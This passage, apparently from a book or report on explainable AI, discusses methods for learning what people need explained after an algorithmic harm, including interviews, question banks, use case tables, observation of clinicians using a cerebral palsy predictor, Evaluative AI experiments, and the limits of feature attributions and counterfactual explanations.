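Obaidi and colleagues conclude that different methods capture different perspectives, and they recommend combining interviews with surveys. The recommendation is reasonable, but the difference in methods may not explain why the answers overlapped so little. The nine interviewees who saw the list first mentioned 109 needs, and 105 of those were distinct. If people interviewed in the same way at the same company rarely repeat each other, two batches of interviews might overlap as little as interviews and a survey. One engineer also did most of the sorting, and a stricter or looser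 definition of "the same" need would change every figure. Whatever the cause, an organisation that uses one method with a handful of people should assume it has missed most of what others would ask.

### Prepared questions and personas

People often can't think of questions about a system they don't understand, so researchers have written questions to prompt them. The best-known collection is the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank in *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020). Four of its nine main categories cover the data a system learned from, its output, its performance and how it works overall. The other five are about a single result, and cover why the system produced it, why it did not produce another, what would happen if something changed, how to get a different result, and what could change without altering this one.

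Liao and colleagues started a bank of user questions by working out which questions each existing technique for explaining models could answer. They then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. The practitioners listed questions that users had asked or might ask, then went through cards showing the bank's categories. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and the bank's categories covered 124 of them. The researchers set aside 22 of the rest as too specific to one product and used the other 24 to extend the bank.

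A list made this way favours questions that already have a technical answer, and it relies on what designers remember about users. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 art historians talking through their use of an image-search tool and matched their remarks to the question bank. The researchers had to add 11 questions, including who was responsible for the system. They also had trouble telling some of the existing questions apart, such as how the system makes predictions and what its overall logic is.

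In *Information That Matters*, 24 people, mostly job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers, had to vote on whether to adopt an AI system, either one that predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that monitors older people. Participants asked whatever they liked for 15 minutes, then continued for another 15 with a shortened question bank in front of them, while a researcher answered aloud. They asked 13 types of question about the system's context and use that were not in the original bank, such as why anyone wanted to deploy the system, who was responsible and what would happen afterwards. People who saw high risks tended to ask about intentions, while those who saw low risks asked how the system worked. Someone who has already been harmed seems likely to start by asking about intentions.

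In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) recommend asking people why they would ask each question and what a good answer would look like. They tried this with nine doctors and research nurses discussing a system for predicting events such as unplanned hospital stays. All nine wanted to know why a patient was at risk, but for different reasons. Some wanted to choose the next step in the patient's care, for example, and others wanted to judge whether to believe the prediction. An answer that suits one of these purposes may be useless for the other.

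The nine clinicians asked 54 questions in total, from 3 to 12 each. The clinician who asked 12 had extensive experience with AI. A tally of questions therefore partly reflects how much people already know, and an organisation that answers the most frequent questions first may neglect the people who know least.

A *persona* is an invented person who stands for a group of real ones. To create one, a researcher surveys or interviews users, groups those with similar answers and writes a short profile of each group. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that derived five personas from 61 users' answers about recommender systems. Personas can remind a team that its readers differ, but five profiles will leave out a lot if nine interviewees can have 105 different needs. A persona also can't correct the team's misunderstandings, as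 a real user could.

### Comments on a written sequence of steps

A *use case table* describes one task with a piece of software step by step, listing what the user does, how the system responds, and what happens if something goes wrong. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues, 2027; preprint November 2026) tested whether people can identify what they need explained just by reading such tables.

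Thirteen employees of the German company Avacon Netz each read 12 tables. Six tables were about Microsoft Teams, which the company had long used, and six were about Envilio, a specialist tool for designing electrical grids that it had recently introduced. After a short introduction to the categories of explanation needs, the employees read every step and typed anything they needed explained into a box beside it. This took 40 to 50 minutes. Two researchers then classified the comments, discarded remarks such as "very good", and agreed on the category about 76 per cent of the time.

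The study identified 153 needs, 105 for Envilio and 48 for Teams. The Teams tables had more steps (76 against 67), so the number of steps doesn't explain the difference. Employees may have needed less explained about Teams because they already knew it, or because it is easier to understand than Envilio, which is more specialised. The study can't separate these reasons, because every employee knew Teams better than Envilio. Researchers could test them by comparing new and experienced users of the same tool.

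The method produced about 12 needs per person, which looks as productive as interviews, and it doesn't take up an interviewer's time. However, Burgath and colleagues counted a need again each time another person wrote it, so their total isn't comparable with the personnel study's count of distinct needs. Somebody also has to write the tables. Only one need concerned the user interface, probably because the tables don't show what is on the screen.

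It is also unknown whether the employees would have had these needs while using the software. The paper cites an older study of usability problems in which only 24 per cent of the problem types were found both by experts who read use cases and by people who tested the software. The experts alone found another 42 per cent, and the testers alone found 34 per cent.

### Needs that people report but do not have

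*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say about an imagined situation and what they would want or do in a real one. A related problem, which researchers call the *why-not mentality*, is the habit of saying yes to any explanation offered because it seems to have no downside. This habit may partly explain why so many of the physicians in Diprose and colleagues' survey preferred explainable AI.

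Asking about real events reduces the first problem. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) asked people which three programs they had used most recently and what they had needed explained in them. It then asked what they had done at that moment and whether the need had caused any physical or emotional reaction. Someone who reports phoning the helpline three times gives better evidence of a need than someone who says more detail would be nice. People can still misremember, but biometric sensors are not yet a reliable alternative.

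Making people choose counters their habit of saying yes. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, 20 software practitioners rated 21 qualities of a good requirement and gave most of them high marks. The researchers learned more by asking for the five most and five least important. A lender could similarly list ten pieces of information, state the drawbacks, such as a longer letter or a two-week wait, and let each person pick three. It could also include an item that should interest nobody, such as the version number of its database software. If half the respondents want that too, the lender should give their other answers less weight.

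### Needs in reviews and complaints

People also reveal what they need explained without being asked, for example in app reviews. An analyst collects the reviews, picks out those that show a need for explanation, sorts the needs by subject and finds someone who can answer them. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Voß and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a navigation app, where a filter looked for certain words and phrases and engineers checked the results.

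In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) read 1,730 reviews of eight apps and found a need for explanation in only 77, fewer than 5 per cent. They then trained a language model to find such reviews, and it achieved a weighted F-score of 86 per cent on 486 reviews of four other apps.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. An F-score combines the share of flagged reviews that contain a need with the share of needs the program finds. The weighted version averages the scores for reviews with and without needs, weighted by how common each kind is. If 5 per cent of reviews contained a need, a program that never flagged anything would still score about 93 per cent. Anyone buying such a tool should ask what share of needs it misses.

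Even human readers disagree about what an app reviewer wants to know. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider, 2026) uses a collection that includes 2,185 reviews showing a need for explanation. In a third of these, the reviewer never asked for an explanation and only showed confusion or surprise. Two raters gave each of 104 reviews four labels, such as whether the need concerned an update or a fault. They agreed on 75 per cent of the labels, but on all four for only 35 reviews. The researchers chose these 104 reviews deliberately and later refined the labels, so agreement might be higher in ordinary use. An interviewer could have settled many of the disagreements by asking the reviewer one question.

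After a harm, the equivalent sources are complaints, appeals and recorded calls. In them, people describe real needs in their own words, but they come only from people who knew something had gone wrong and had the energy to complain. Reviews are a poorer source. Maria, for example, had no reason to review the police's face-matching software.

### Simulated respondents

A researcher can also describe someone, such as a renter who was refused a loan, and have a language model answer as that person would. This is fast and almost free, but the evidence on its accuracy is discouraging. Most of that evidence concerns social attitudes and product design, not what people need explained.

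*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with those of real people in two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. The models reproduced the overall spread of answers reasonably well. But none predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple statistical method based on facts such as age, sex and education, and in the international survey they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Americans' politics explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real answers about confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in simulated ones. A lender that relied on simulated answers might write separate letters for groups whose needs hardly differ.

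*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found a similar loss of individual differences. Each of its 14,000 simulated respondents had the attributes of one real participant in a European survey. The real people's answers varied along nearly ten separate dimensions, while the simulated answers varied along about five.

More detailed personas don't always make simulated people more accurate. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), simulated design preferences differed from human ones in 46 per cent of tasks when the personas had no features, and detailed personas did no better. The human participants often mentioned their feelings, whereas many of the models' reasons read like general guidelines. Detail did help in *PrivacySIM* (2026), which simulated people's privacy behaviour. Without it, the models defaulted to an average user and did badly on people who were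 unusually protective of their data. Someone harmed by a system may be just as unlike the average user.

Newer models may do better than these, though the larger models Chen and colleagues tested stereotyped people at least as much as the smallest. For now, a simulated applicant might help catch a confusing question before a survey goes out, but the answers should come from people.

It is safer to have a language model help write up a need that a real person has expressed. With the tool in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, six practitioners drafted explanation requirements in 23.5 per cent less time, and 18 developers saw no significant difference in quality. Some drafts were still too vague to use. One required explanations to make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand but didn't specify which parts were hard. The tool also can't check whether a requirement matches what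 the person meant, so somebody has to ask them.

### Asking someone who has been harmed

None of these studies interviewed people about a harm they had suffered. The two workplace studies looked at a personnel system, an office program and a design tool, where the worst likely outcome was some wasted time. Their rates of needs per hour are little help in deciding how to interview Maria after a night in a cell.

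Someone harmed by a system the police use doesn't have to imagine the situation, so hypothetical bias matters less. But she may not trust an interviewer from the police, and she may worry that her words will weaken a legal claim. If possible, the interviewer should be independent and tell her who will see the notes. She should be able to bring someone, skip questions and stop. Starting from the existing records is also kinder than making her tell the whole story again. A private interview is a better start than a focus group, though people harmed by the same system may later want to meet, partly to learn that they were not the only ones.

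People may be unaware of part of the harm. In pilot interviews for *Interactive Counterfactual Exploration of Algorithmic Harms in Recommender Systems* (2024), no participant initially knew that these systems can stereotype their users, but participants considered it serious once they heard about it. Open questions alone would not have revealed this concern. An interviewer could ask people what they need explained, tell them what the investigation has found, and then ask again. The interviewer should keep the two sets of answers separate, because the second may reflect what the person has just heard.

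A use case table also adapts well if it describes what happened instead of what should happen. For the refused loan applicant, an invented version might look like this:

| What the lender's records show | What she writes beside it |
|---|---|
| Another company supplied her rental history | Which company? Can I see what it sent you? |
| The model gave her a score of 0.58 | Does that mean you think I won't pay? |
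| The system recommended refusal because the threshold was 0.65 | Who picked 0.65? |
| The loan officer followed the recommendation | Did anyone look at my payments? |
| The lender sent a letter | Why did it say nothing about my rental history? |

The table can prompt questions only about steps the lender wrote down, so it needs an empty row for anything the lender left out.

A full interview could then run as follows. The order draws on the studies above, but it has not been tried with people who have been harmed.

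1. Say who is asking and why, and which questions the organisation may be unable to answer.
2. Ask what happened, what the worst part was and what she still doesn't understand, without showing her any categories.
3. Ask why each question matters to her and what a useful answer would contain. "I just want to know" is a good enough reason.
4. Go through the table of events together.
5. Tell her what the investigation has found. Then show her a short list of further questions, including who was responsible, whether it happened to others, what has changed and how she can contest the decision.
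6. Ask which three questions she most needs answered, and by when.
7. Write each need as a requirement and read it back to her.

Asking people what they need explained doesn't extend legal deadlines. An American lender must still send its refusal notice on time, and can use what it learns from the interview to improve a later explanation.

If a system has harmed hundreds of people, the organisation can't interview them all. It could interview a dozen whose circumstances differ as much as possible, and use their questions to write a short survey for the rest. The survey will show which needs are common enough to address in a standard letter, but the organisation should not use it to decide which other needs deserve an answer. If only Maria asks what the police will tell her children, who watched the arrest, the police still owe her a reply.

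## Watching people at work and testing prototypes

Interviews and surveys work only if people can say what they need explained. That can be hard for someone who has never used the system, or whose work relies on a skill they can't put into words. Researchers can instead watch people work, give them a *prototype* (an early version of a system or an explanation), and note what they do and what they ask. In the most detailed account of this approach, Sporsem and colleagues followed a team in Norway building a tool to predict cerebral palsy in infants.

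### Nine infants in a Norwegian clinic

Cerebral palsy is a lifelong movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. It has no biological marker, so specially trained clinicians watch how an infant moves. They can usually make a confident diagnosis only when the child is between one and two years old. One of them described the judgement as partly a "gut feeling". Treatment helps most if it starts before six months, so an early prediction could help children who have the condition. It could also help the children who turn out not to have it, who make up about nine in ten of those in the screening programme.

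*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy* (Groos, Adde and colleagues, 2022) presented a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a video of its movements. The video need only be three minutes long, and parents can record it on a phone. The team still needed an explanation that would lead clinicians to trust the predictions, which standard techniques for explaining models had not produced.

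Sporsem and colleagues followed the team for 18 months. They interviewed its members eight times and sat in on ten of its meetings. One researcher, dressed in scrubs, spent 73 hours observing clinicians at work. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants.

The team began by asking the clinicians what explanations they would need. The clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups, because they had no experience with such a system. They were also thinking about their real patients and saw the exercise as an interruption. Building several kinds of explanation and comparing them in a laboratory would have cost too much, so the team decided to show the clinicians a prediction without an explanation and see what they asked. The team could reveal each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on the infant's further treatment, to limit the effect on care.

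The system predicted a risk of 1 per cent for infant 1. The clinicians had reached the same conclusion, so they shrugged and asked no questions.

Hanne, a specialist in cerebral palsy, was optimistic about infant 2 but had noticed some slightly worrying signs and planned to examine the child again in three months. The system again predicted 1 per cent. Its apparent certainty troubled her, and she asked, "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?" The developers concluded that she wanted to compare her own judgement with the prediction and had little interest in how the model worked.

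The team watched clinicians for three days to learn how they normally compare judgements. In one case, a clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video and two colleagues did not. She played the relevant ten seconds or so, then replayed them while pointing at the screen. After the third replay, both colleagues agreed with her, although nobody had said aloud what the signs were.

The developers built their explanation around this habit by adding a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second window of the video, so that clinicians could find and replay the high-risk parts. For infant 3, the system predicted an overall risk of 8 per cent, and Hanne wondered why it was not 0 or 1. The graph rose near the end of the video, so she and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds. They saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence without other signs.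 "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," she said.

The clinicians broadly agreed with the predictions for infants 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. For infant 8, the system predicted a 76 per cent risk, but the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and carried out a standard assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did rather poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy and kept their conclusion, but decided to watch the child more closely.

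The team was pleased that the clinicians had taken the prediction seriously without simply accepting it. But the prediction seems to have influenced the infant's care despite the precaution. Sporsem and colleagues do not report whether infant 8 turned out to have cerebral palsy, so it is unclear whether the extra attention was valuable or only worried the parents.

### Evaluative requirements

Sporsem and colleagues call what the clinicians needed an *evaluative requirement*, which specifies what evidence a system must show, how it must organise that evidence, and what users must be able to do with it. It is meant to let users form hypotheses, then test and revise them by comparing the system's output with their own assessment. A testable version for the clinic might be that a clinician must be able to replay, within ten seconds of opening the graph, any window with a predicted risk above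 the system's cut-off of 35 per cent.

The developers had expected the clinicians to want a technical account of the model. Several later realised that they wanted one themselves, because they felt responsible for whether the predictions were right, and that they had assumed the clinicians felt the same. Developers explaining a harm could easily make the same mistake.

For example, a lender could show its loan officers an applicant's payment record next to the facts that lowered her score. An officer could then see that she had never missed a payment and question the recommendation to refuse her.

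The graph shows where the predicted risk was high but not why, which is an important weakness in an explanation. Hanne and her colleague found a clenched fist in the high-risk part of the video, but the model may have responded to something else in those seconds. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians assume that the system reasons as they do and don't check its output carefully enough. When its output differs from their own assessment, they may assume that they have overlooked something. Hanne had that thought about infant 8, although it led her to take a careful second look.

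### Bluster and Prudence

The idea of evaluative requirements draws on *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023), which compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster, and that decision-makers would do better with an approach like Prudence's, which he calls *Evaluative AI*.

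His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses and lets the doctor explore each one. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it. It lists the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor makes the diagnosis without a recommendation from the tool.

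Miller mainly argues that this fits how good decision-makers think. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who made the best decisions quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. A tool that only gives reasons for its own recommendation doesn't help users find the evidence against it.

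He proposes Evaluative AI for fairly infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He admits that it takes more effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

The Norwegian system only partly follows this model. It gives a single risk score, which is closer to Bluster, and it doesn't set out evidence for competing diagnoses. The clinicians made up their minds before they saw the score because of the precaution about treatment, but in ordinary use they might see the score first and be more influenced by it.

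Experiments on Evaluative AI have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Some saw a model's recommendation and the evidence for it, while others saw the evidence for and against each price level with no recommendation. When the model was wrong, 74 per cent of answers in the recommendation group followed it, while 53 per cent in the evidence group matched its hidden prediction. When the model was right, 18 per cent of answers in the recommendation group differed from its prediction, compared with 24 per cent in the evidence group. Overall, the evidence group made better judgements.

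However, the model was wrong on half the questions, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. If it had been wrong only one time in ten and people had behaved the same way, they would have wrongly followed or wrongly departed from the model in about 23 of every 100 decisions with a recommendation, and about 27 with evidence alone. The advantage of Evaluative AI may therefore depend on how often the model is wrong. Evidence can also mislead people. For one house, the evidence strongly supported the wrong price, and all the participants chose it.

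In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to estimate whether each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants who could open evidence for and against an answer did not do significantly better than those without any help. Only 57 of the 91 people who could open the evidence did so in every round.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of words contained a given theme. Accuracy was similar with and without AI recommendations, but people who got recommendations accepted that the theme was present on weaker evidence. People who could explore evidence without a recommendation kept about the same standard as those with no AI, but they were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. In cases like Maria's,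 a police force could find that its officers were as accurate as before and still be arresting more innocent people, because the officers had begun to accept weaker matches.

All three experiments used members of the public and invented tasks, so they provide little evidence about specialists like Hanne. They do suggest that letting people check a prediction is easier to defend than withholding it.

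### How far the Norwegian study goes

The study covered one clinic, three clinicians and nine infants. Sporsem and colleagues do not claim that its results hold everywhere, and they call for tests in other fields. A radiology study they cite offers some support. In that study, doctors examined the regions of a scan that a system had marked as abnormal and then formed their own view.

A more serious limit is that the study measured success by whether clinicians trusted the system and used its predictions. It did not test whether they made better decisions. A misleading graph could also lead them to trust the system, particularly if it made them think they understood the model when they did not.

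Two of the four authors had also been participants, and one of them, the hospital and the university may profit if the system goes on sale. The other two authors collected and analysed the data, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

### Why asking worked in one study and failed in the other

Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues compared elicitation methods and found that interviews were the most efficient way to learn what people needed explained. In Norway, however, developers learned almost nothing by asking directly. Sporsem and colleagues say the two findings are in tension, but differences between the studies can explain most of the tension.

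| | Personnel software in Germany | Cerebral palsy predictor in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine administration | Judging an infant's movements, with treatment at stake |
| Familiarity | Staff already used the software, and used it again for three minutes before answering | Clinicians had no experience of such a system when the team first asked |
| Kind of knowledge | Mostly things people can describe, such as an unclear term | Partly *tacit*, meaning that people use it without being able to state it |
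| Methods | Interviews, focus groups and a survey, but no observation | Questions and mock-ups, then observation with a working system |
| Measure of success | Distinct needs per hour | Whether clinicians trusted and used the predictions |

Obaidi and colleagues showed only that interviews were more efficient than two other ways of asking. They did not compare interviews with observation, and they caution that their results may not apply to AI systems. Counting needs per hour also weights a trivial question the same as one that determines whether anybody uses the system.

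The Norwegian study also did not compare observation fairly with interviews. The developers asked their questions before the clinicians had used the system and did most of their watching afterwards, so having a working system may have mattered more than the method. Hanne put the decisive need into words once she had a prediction that conflicted with her own view, and she explained in a later interview why the graph helped. She could say what she needed when she had a case in front of her, but not when she had to imagine the system. The clinicians would probably not have thought, however, to tell an interviewer about the silent agreement over the replayed video.

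### When to ask and when to watch

A reasonable rule is to interview people if they can recall what happened and say what puzzled them. If they would otherwise have to imagine the system, or if the need arises during skilled work they can't fully describe, it is better to watch them first and then ask about what they did. Nobody has tested this rule directly, but it fits both studies.

Researchers can ask the refused loan applicant, because she has the letter and knows what she doesn't understand. They should watch the loan officer instead, because he may sincerely say that he considers each file as a whole, yet accept most recommendations without opening the payment record. Researchers should ask Maria about her arrest, and the police should let them watch how officers compare photographs.

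Watching people at work takes more time and effort than interviewing them. The longest interview in the German study took 33 minutes, while the Norwegian team spent three days observing in the clinic, needed permission from its head, and met the clinicians again after each infant. An organisation can limit the effort by interviewing two or three people first. It can carry on with interviews if their answers are specific, but if they say only that they want "more transparency", it should show them a real case.

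It is also better to include some cases where the output is likely to surprise people. The system and the clinicians clearly disagreed only about infants 2 and 8. If disagreements come up in two cases out of nine, a team that watches only three cases has a 47 per cent chance of seeing none, and could easily conclude that nobody needs an explanation.

People may also behave differently when someone is watching. An officer who knows that an observer is interested in false matches will probably study the photographs more carefully than usual. System logs can show how long officers usually spend on a match when nobody is observing them.

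### When nobody can stage the harm

Researchers can't repeat Maria's arrest to see what she asks, but three other methods bring people closer to the event than an abstract question does.

A scenario, or vignette, describes an invented situation and asks people to react to it or make a decision. Luckcuck and colleagues note that vignettes can help with ethical subjects, where people asked directly tend to give answers that make them look good.

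*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI display for the emergency treatment of injured children. Clinicians from six US health organisations watched 12 simulated cases and had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The researchers made a quarter of the AI's recommendations wrong, which would have been indefensible with real patients.

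Afterwards, the clinicians described what they would need to know before relying on such a system. One surgeon wanted to know how its makers had trained it and whose recommendations it used. Others worried about the legal consequences of ignoring it. The scenarios thus raised questions about responsibility as well as the display.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no support. Information alone did not significantly improve the odds, but the two kinds of support did not differ significantly either. This is a reason to be cautious about withholding recommendations in emergencies, when people don't have the time that Evaluative AI requires.

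Preparation took the most effort. Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians and interviewed nine before they built the display. They then offered to pay the 35 clinicians who took part, and had to discard all 12 cases from one person who had trouble playing two of the videos. The main risk to participants was professional embarrassment, since a wrong answer could suggest that a doctor would have failed a real child. The researchers kept the answers anonymous and collected names for payment separately. For people who have been harmed, distress is the greater risk. A scenario for Maria should not resemble her own arrest unless she agrees beforehand.

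To **reconstruct a past case**, the people involved go through its records and stop at each decision to say what they knew then and what they would have needed to know. The review of infant 8 is a small documented example, though nobody had been harmed. Hanne had the original video, the prediction and her own earlier conclusion, and she could see exactly where they differed.

The review required only a three-minute recording, time to watch it again and repeat the assessment, and a meeting with the developers. After a harm, a review could take much more work if staff have to recover old scores or an earlier version of the model. The review also made Hanne doubt her own judgement and may have led to extra examinations for a healthy child. In an investigation of a harm, staff could also face discipline for what they reveal.

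Knowing the outcome makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. The police could reduce this problem by showing a set of old matches, including Maria's, to officers who were not involved and asking what they would check before making an arrest. They should use her photograph only with her permission.

In a **participatory workshop**, affected people answer questions about an explanation and help decide what it should contain. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a project that used participatory design for a robot that gives social support. Participants accepted the robot more readily after the project than before.

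Greater acceptance of a system is a poor measure of success after a harm, because a workshop that produces it may have served the system's owner better than the participants. *A cold, technical decision-maker* offers a more useful model, because its workshops with lay people showed why they would want an explanation, including to make an appeal.

Luckcuck and colleagues don't give the robot project's costs or describe any risks to its participants. As a rough guide, a three-hour workshop with ten people and two facilitators takes 36 hours of people's time, not counting preparation and write-up. The organisation should also pay participants and cover their travel and childcare, or it will hear mainly from people who can afford to come.

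A group session carries greater risks than a private interview because someone may become distressed by another person's story or repeat it outside the room. Participants who may have a legal claim need independent advice before they take part. An outside facilitator can meet each person beforehand and let them contribute in writing if they would rather not speak in a group. The organisation should say at the start which parts of the explanation participants can change, and tell them afterwards what it changed and why it rejected other suggestions.

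## Choosing the content for each audience

After tracing a harm and questioning the people involved, an investigator has an account of the cause, usually with gaps, and a list of what people want explained. The investigator still has to turn these into an explanation, because few people except auditors would read the whole account, and some of the questions are based on a mistaken idea of what happened.

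Every version of the explanation must identify the source of the harm accurately, but the other content can vary with the audience's purpose and knowledge. The investigator can start by writing the account in plain sentences and marking those that identify the source. Every version includes the marked sentences, reworded to suit the reader. For the hospital system that used cost as a proxy for need, the marked sentence might be "The score predicted what a patient's care would cost, and hospitals used it to judge how much help the patient needed." The investigator then adds what each audience needs for its purpose and removes other content it already knows.

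The last step is to look for false conclusions the reader might draw. "Your score was below the cut-off" is true of the patient the hospital left out, but she would probably conclude from it that she wasn't ill enough. If an omission gives the reader a false belief about the cause, the letter needs to include the missing fact, even if that makes it longer.

Nobody has tested this rule as a procedure. Another weakness is that the organisation that contributed to the harm usually selects the content. One safeguard is to offer the full account to anyone who asks, with other people's personal data removed. A complainant's lawyer could then see what the short version omitted.

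### The six elements

Most explanations of a harm need some or all of six elements. The table applies them to Maria's arrest after the false face match, with invented details where the story so far has none.

| Element | What Maria's explanation could say | How such explanations go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and to whom | Police arrested her for a robbery she did not commit and held her overnight | The letter regrets "an incident" and never mentions the arrest |
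| The cause | The software matched her with Joan, and nobody compared the photographs | The letter blames the software alone |
| Who was responsible | The officer, the supervisor who approved the arrest, and whoever wrote the rules that allowed it | "The system" did it |
| How certain this is | The logs prove the match. Nobody knows yet how many other people it has happened to | A guess appears as a finding |
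| What has changed | Officers now need other evidence before an arrest. Her record still shows the arrest | A plan appears as a finished repair |
| What she can do | Ask the police to clear her record, complain, get legal advice | The letter gives only a general phone number |

Investigators can establish a pattern across a group without knowing whether it explains one person's case. They might prove that the software makes more false matches among women with Maria's skin colour without showing that this is why it matched Maria. She should hear both the finding and its limit. The entry on changes also needs to cover both what will protect other people and what will happen to Maria's record, since a new rule won't correct it.

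There is a little evidence on how to word these explanations. In *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people to rate possible features of written replies to software users. Participants wanted concrete, concise wording at about the level of a newspaper, and a named person or team to contact. They found a company name alone less useful. The researchers recruited this small sample through personal networks and student channels, and the replies answered app reviews. The study provides no evidence on how to write to someone who has spent a night in a cell, but including a named contact takes little effort.

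### Matching the technique to the task

Some of the content may come from software that explains models. Each explanation technique suits certain tasks and can mislead if the source of the harm is outside what the technique covers.

| Technique | What it produces | Task it suits | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for how much each input raised or lowered one output | Finding a wrong or improper input | The label is wrong, so it accurately explains a prediction of the wrong thing |
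| Counterfactual explanation | A change in the inputs that would have reversed the output | Getting a better result next time | The decision was wrong, so the advice is to adapt to a mistake |
| Similar cases | The past records closest to this one, with their outcomes | Judging whether to rely on one prediction | The records leave out people like her, or share the same fault |
| Error rates by group | How often the system is wrong about each group | Checking for discrimination | The test labels have the same fault as the training labels |
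| Data history | Where the records and labels came from, and who chose them | Finding a bad label or a missing group | The data were sound and people misused the output |

The refused loan applicant shows how an attribution can mislead even when the label is sound. Suppose an average applicant scores 0.80. An otherwise average applicant who rents would get 0.75, one who often changes jobs would get 0.76, and the applicant, who does both, gets 0.58. A common method borrows *Shapley values* from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes:

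renting: ½ [(0.75 − 0.80) + (0.58 − 0.76)] = −0.115

job changes: ½ [(0.76 − 0.80) + (0.58 − 0.75)] = −0.105

The two numbers add up to −0.22, the gap between 0.80 and 0.58. The lender would have approved her with either renting or the job change alone, because 0.75 and 0.76 are both above the threshold of 0.65. But from the two numbers, she might conclude that each did heavy damage by itself. Telling her "Neither renting nor changing jobs would have led to a refusal on its own" is more useful than giving her the numbers.

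An explanation based on similar cases might show the loan officer ten past customers who rented and often changed jobs, and how many of them repaid. This is easy to understand, but the lender knows the outcomes only for people it lent to, and earlier officers may have approved those ten for reasons missing from the records. A data history could reveal this gap. It would help Maria little, because even a perfect history of the training photographs would not show that nobody compared the two faces before she was arrested.

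### What counterfactual explanations assume

Counterfactual explanations are attractive because they are short and don't require the organisation to disclose its model. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the usefulness of these explanations depends on easily overlooked assumptions. They make the same criticism of the principal reasons that American lenders give in refusal letters, because both formats highlight a few features and leave out the rest.

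One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. If the lender tells the applicant that she needed $5,000 more in income, she might look for a better-paid job, and the lender would then record another job change. A program that searches for the smallest sufficient change must also weigh a dollar of income against a month in a job. It may base this on how widely each feature varies in the training data, which doesn't show how difficult each change would be for this applicant.

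The advice may also affect other parts of her life. She might stay with an abusive employer for another year to satisfy the lender. Even then, the advice may fail. Barocas and colleagues point out that these explanations assume a model that is stable, has only two possible outcomes and is *monotonic*, meaning that moving a feature further in the recommended direction never hurts. If the lender retrains its model in the meantime, she could follow all the advice and be refused again. The lender might also approve her at an interest rate she can't afford.

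The lender has some power over the rejected applicant because it chooses what to highlight. "With a steadier job you would have got the loan" and "if you owned your home you would have got the loan" may both be true, and the lender decides which one she hears. Barocas and colleagues find a paradox in this, since an explanation is supposed to respect her autonomy, but the lender would have to learn far more about her life to choose the most helpful one.

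*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) answers some of this by recommending actions instead of changed features, using a causal model to work out what each action would do. In its example, a bank approves a loan if a customer's salary plus five times their savings reaches 225,000 dollars. A customer with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 gets only 200,000. An ordinary counterfactual would be a salary of 100,000, with savings unchanged. But if the customer saves 30 per cent of any raise, a salary of 85,000 brings savings to 28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The raise in the ordinary counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary. However, the bank needs a correct causal model of its customers' finances, and few banks will have one.

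In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) address the problem of retraining by searching for changes that would still be enough if the model shifted somewhat. Allowing for that shift can require more of the applicant. A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a year, which requires no new mathematics.

These replies make counterfactuals better advice for people the system assessed correctly, but they don't help someone who should have been approved.

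### A risk score that predicted costs

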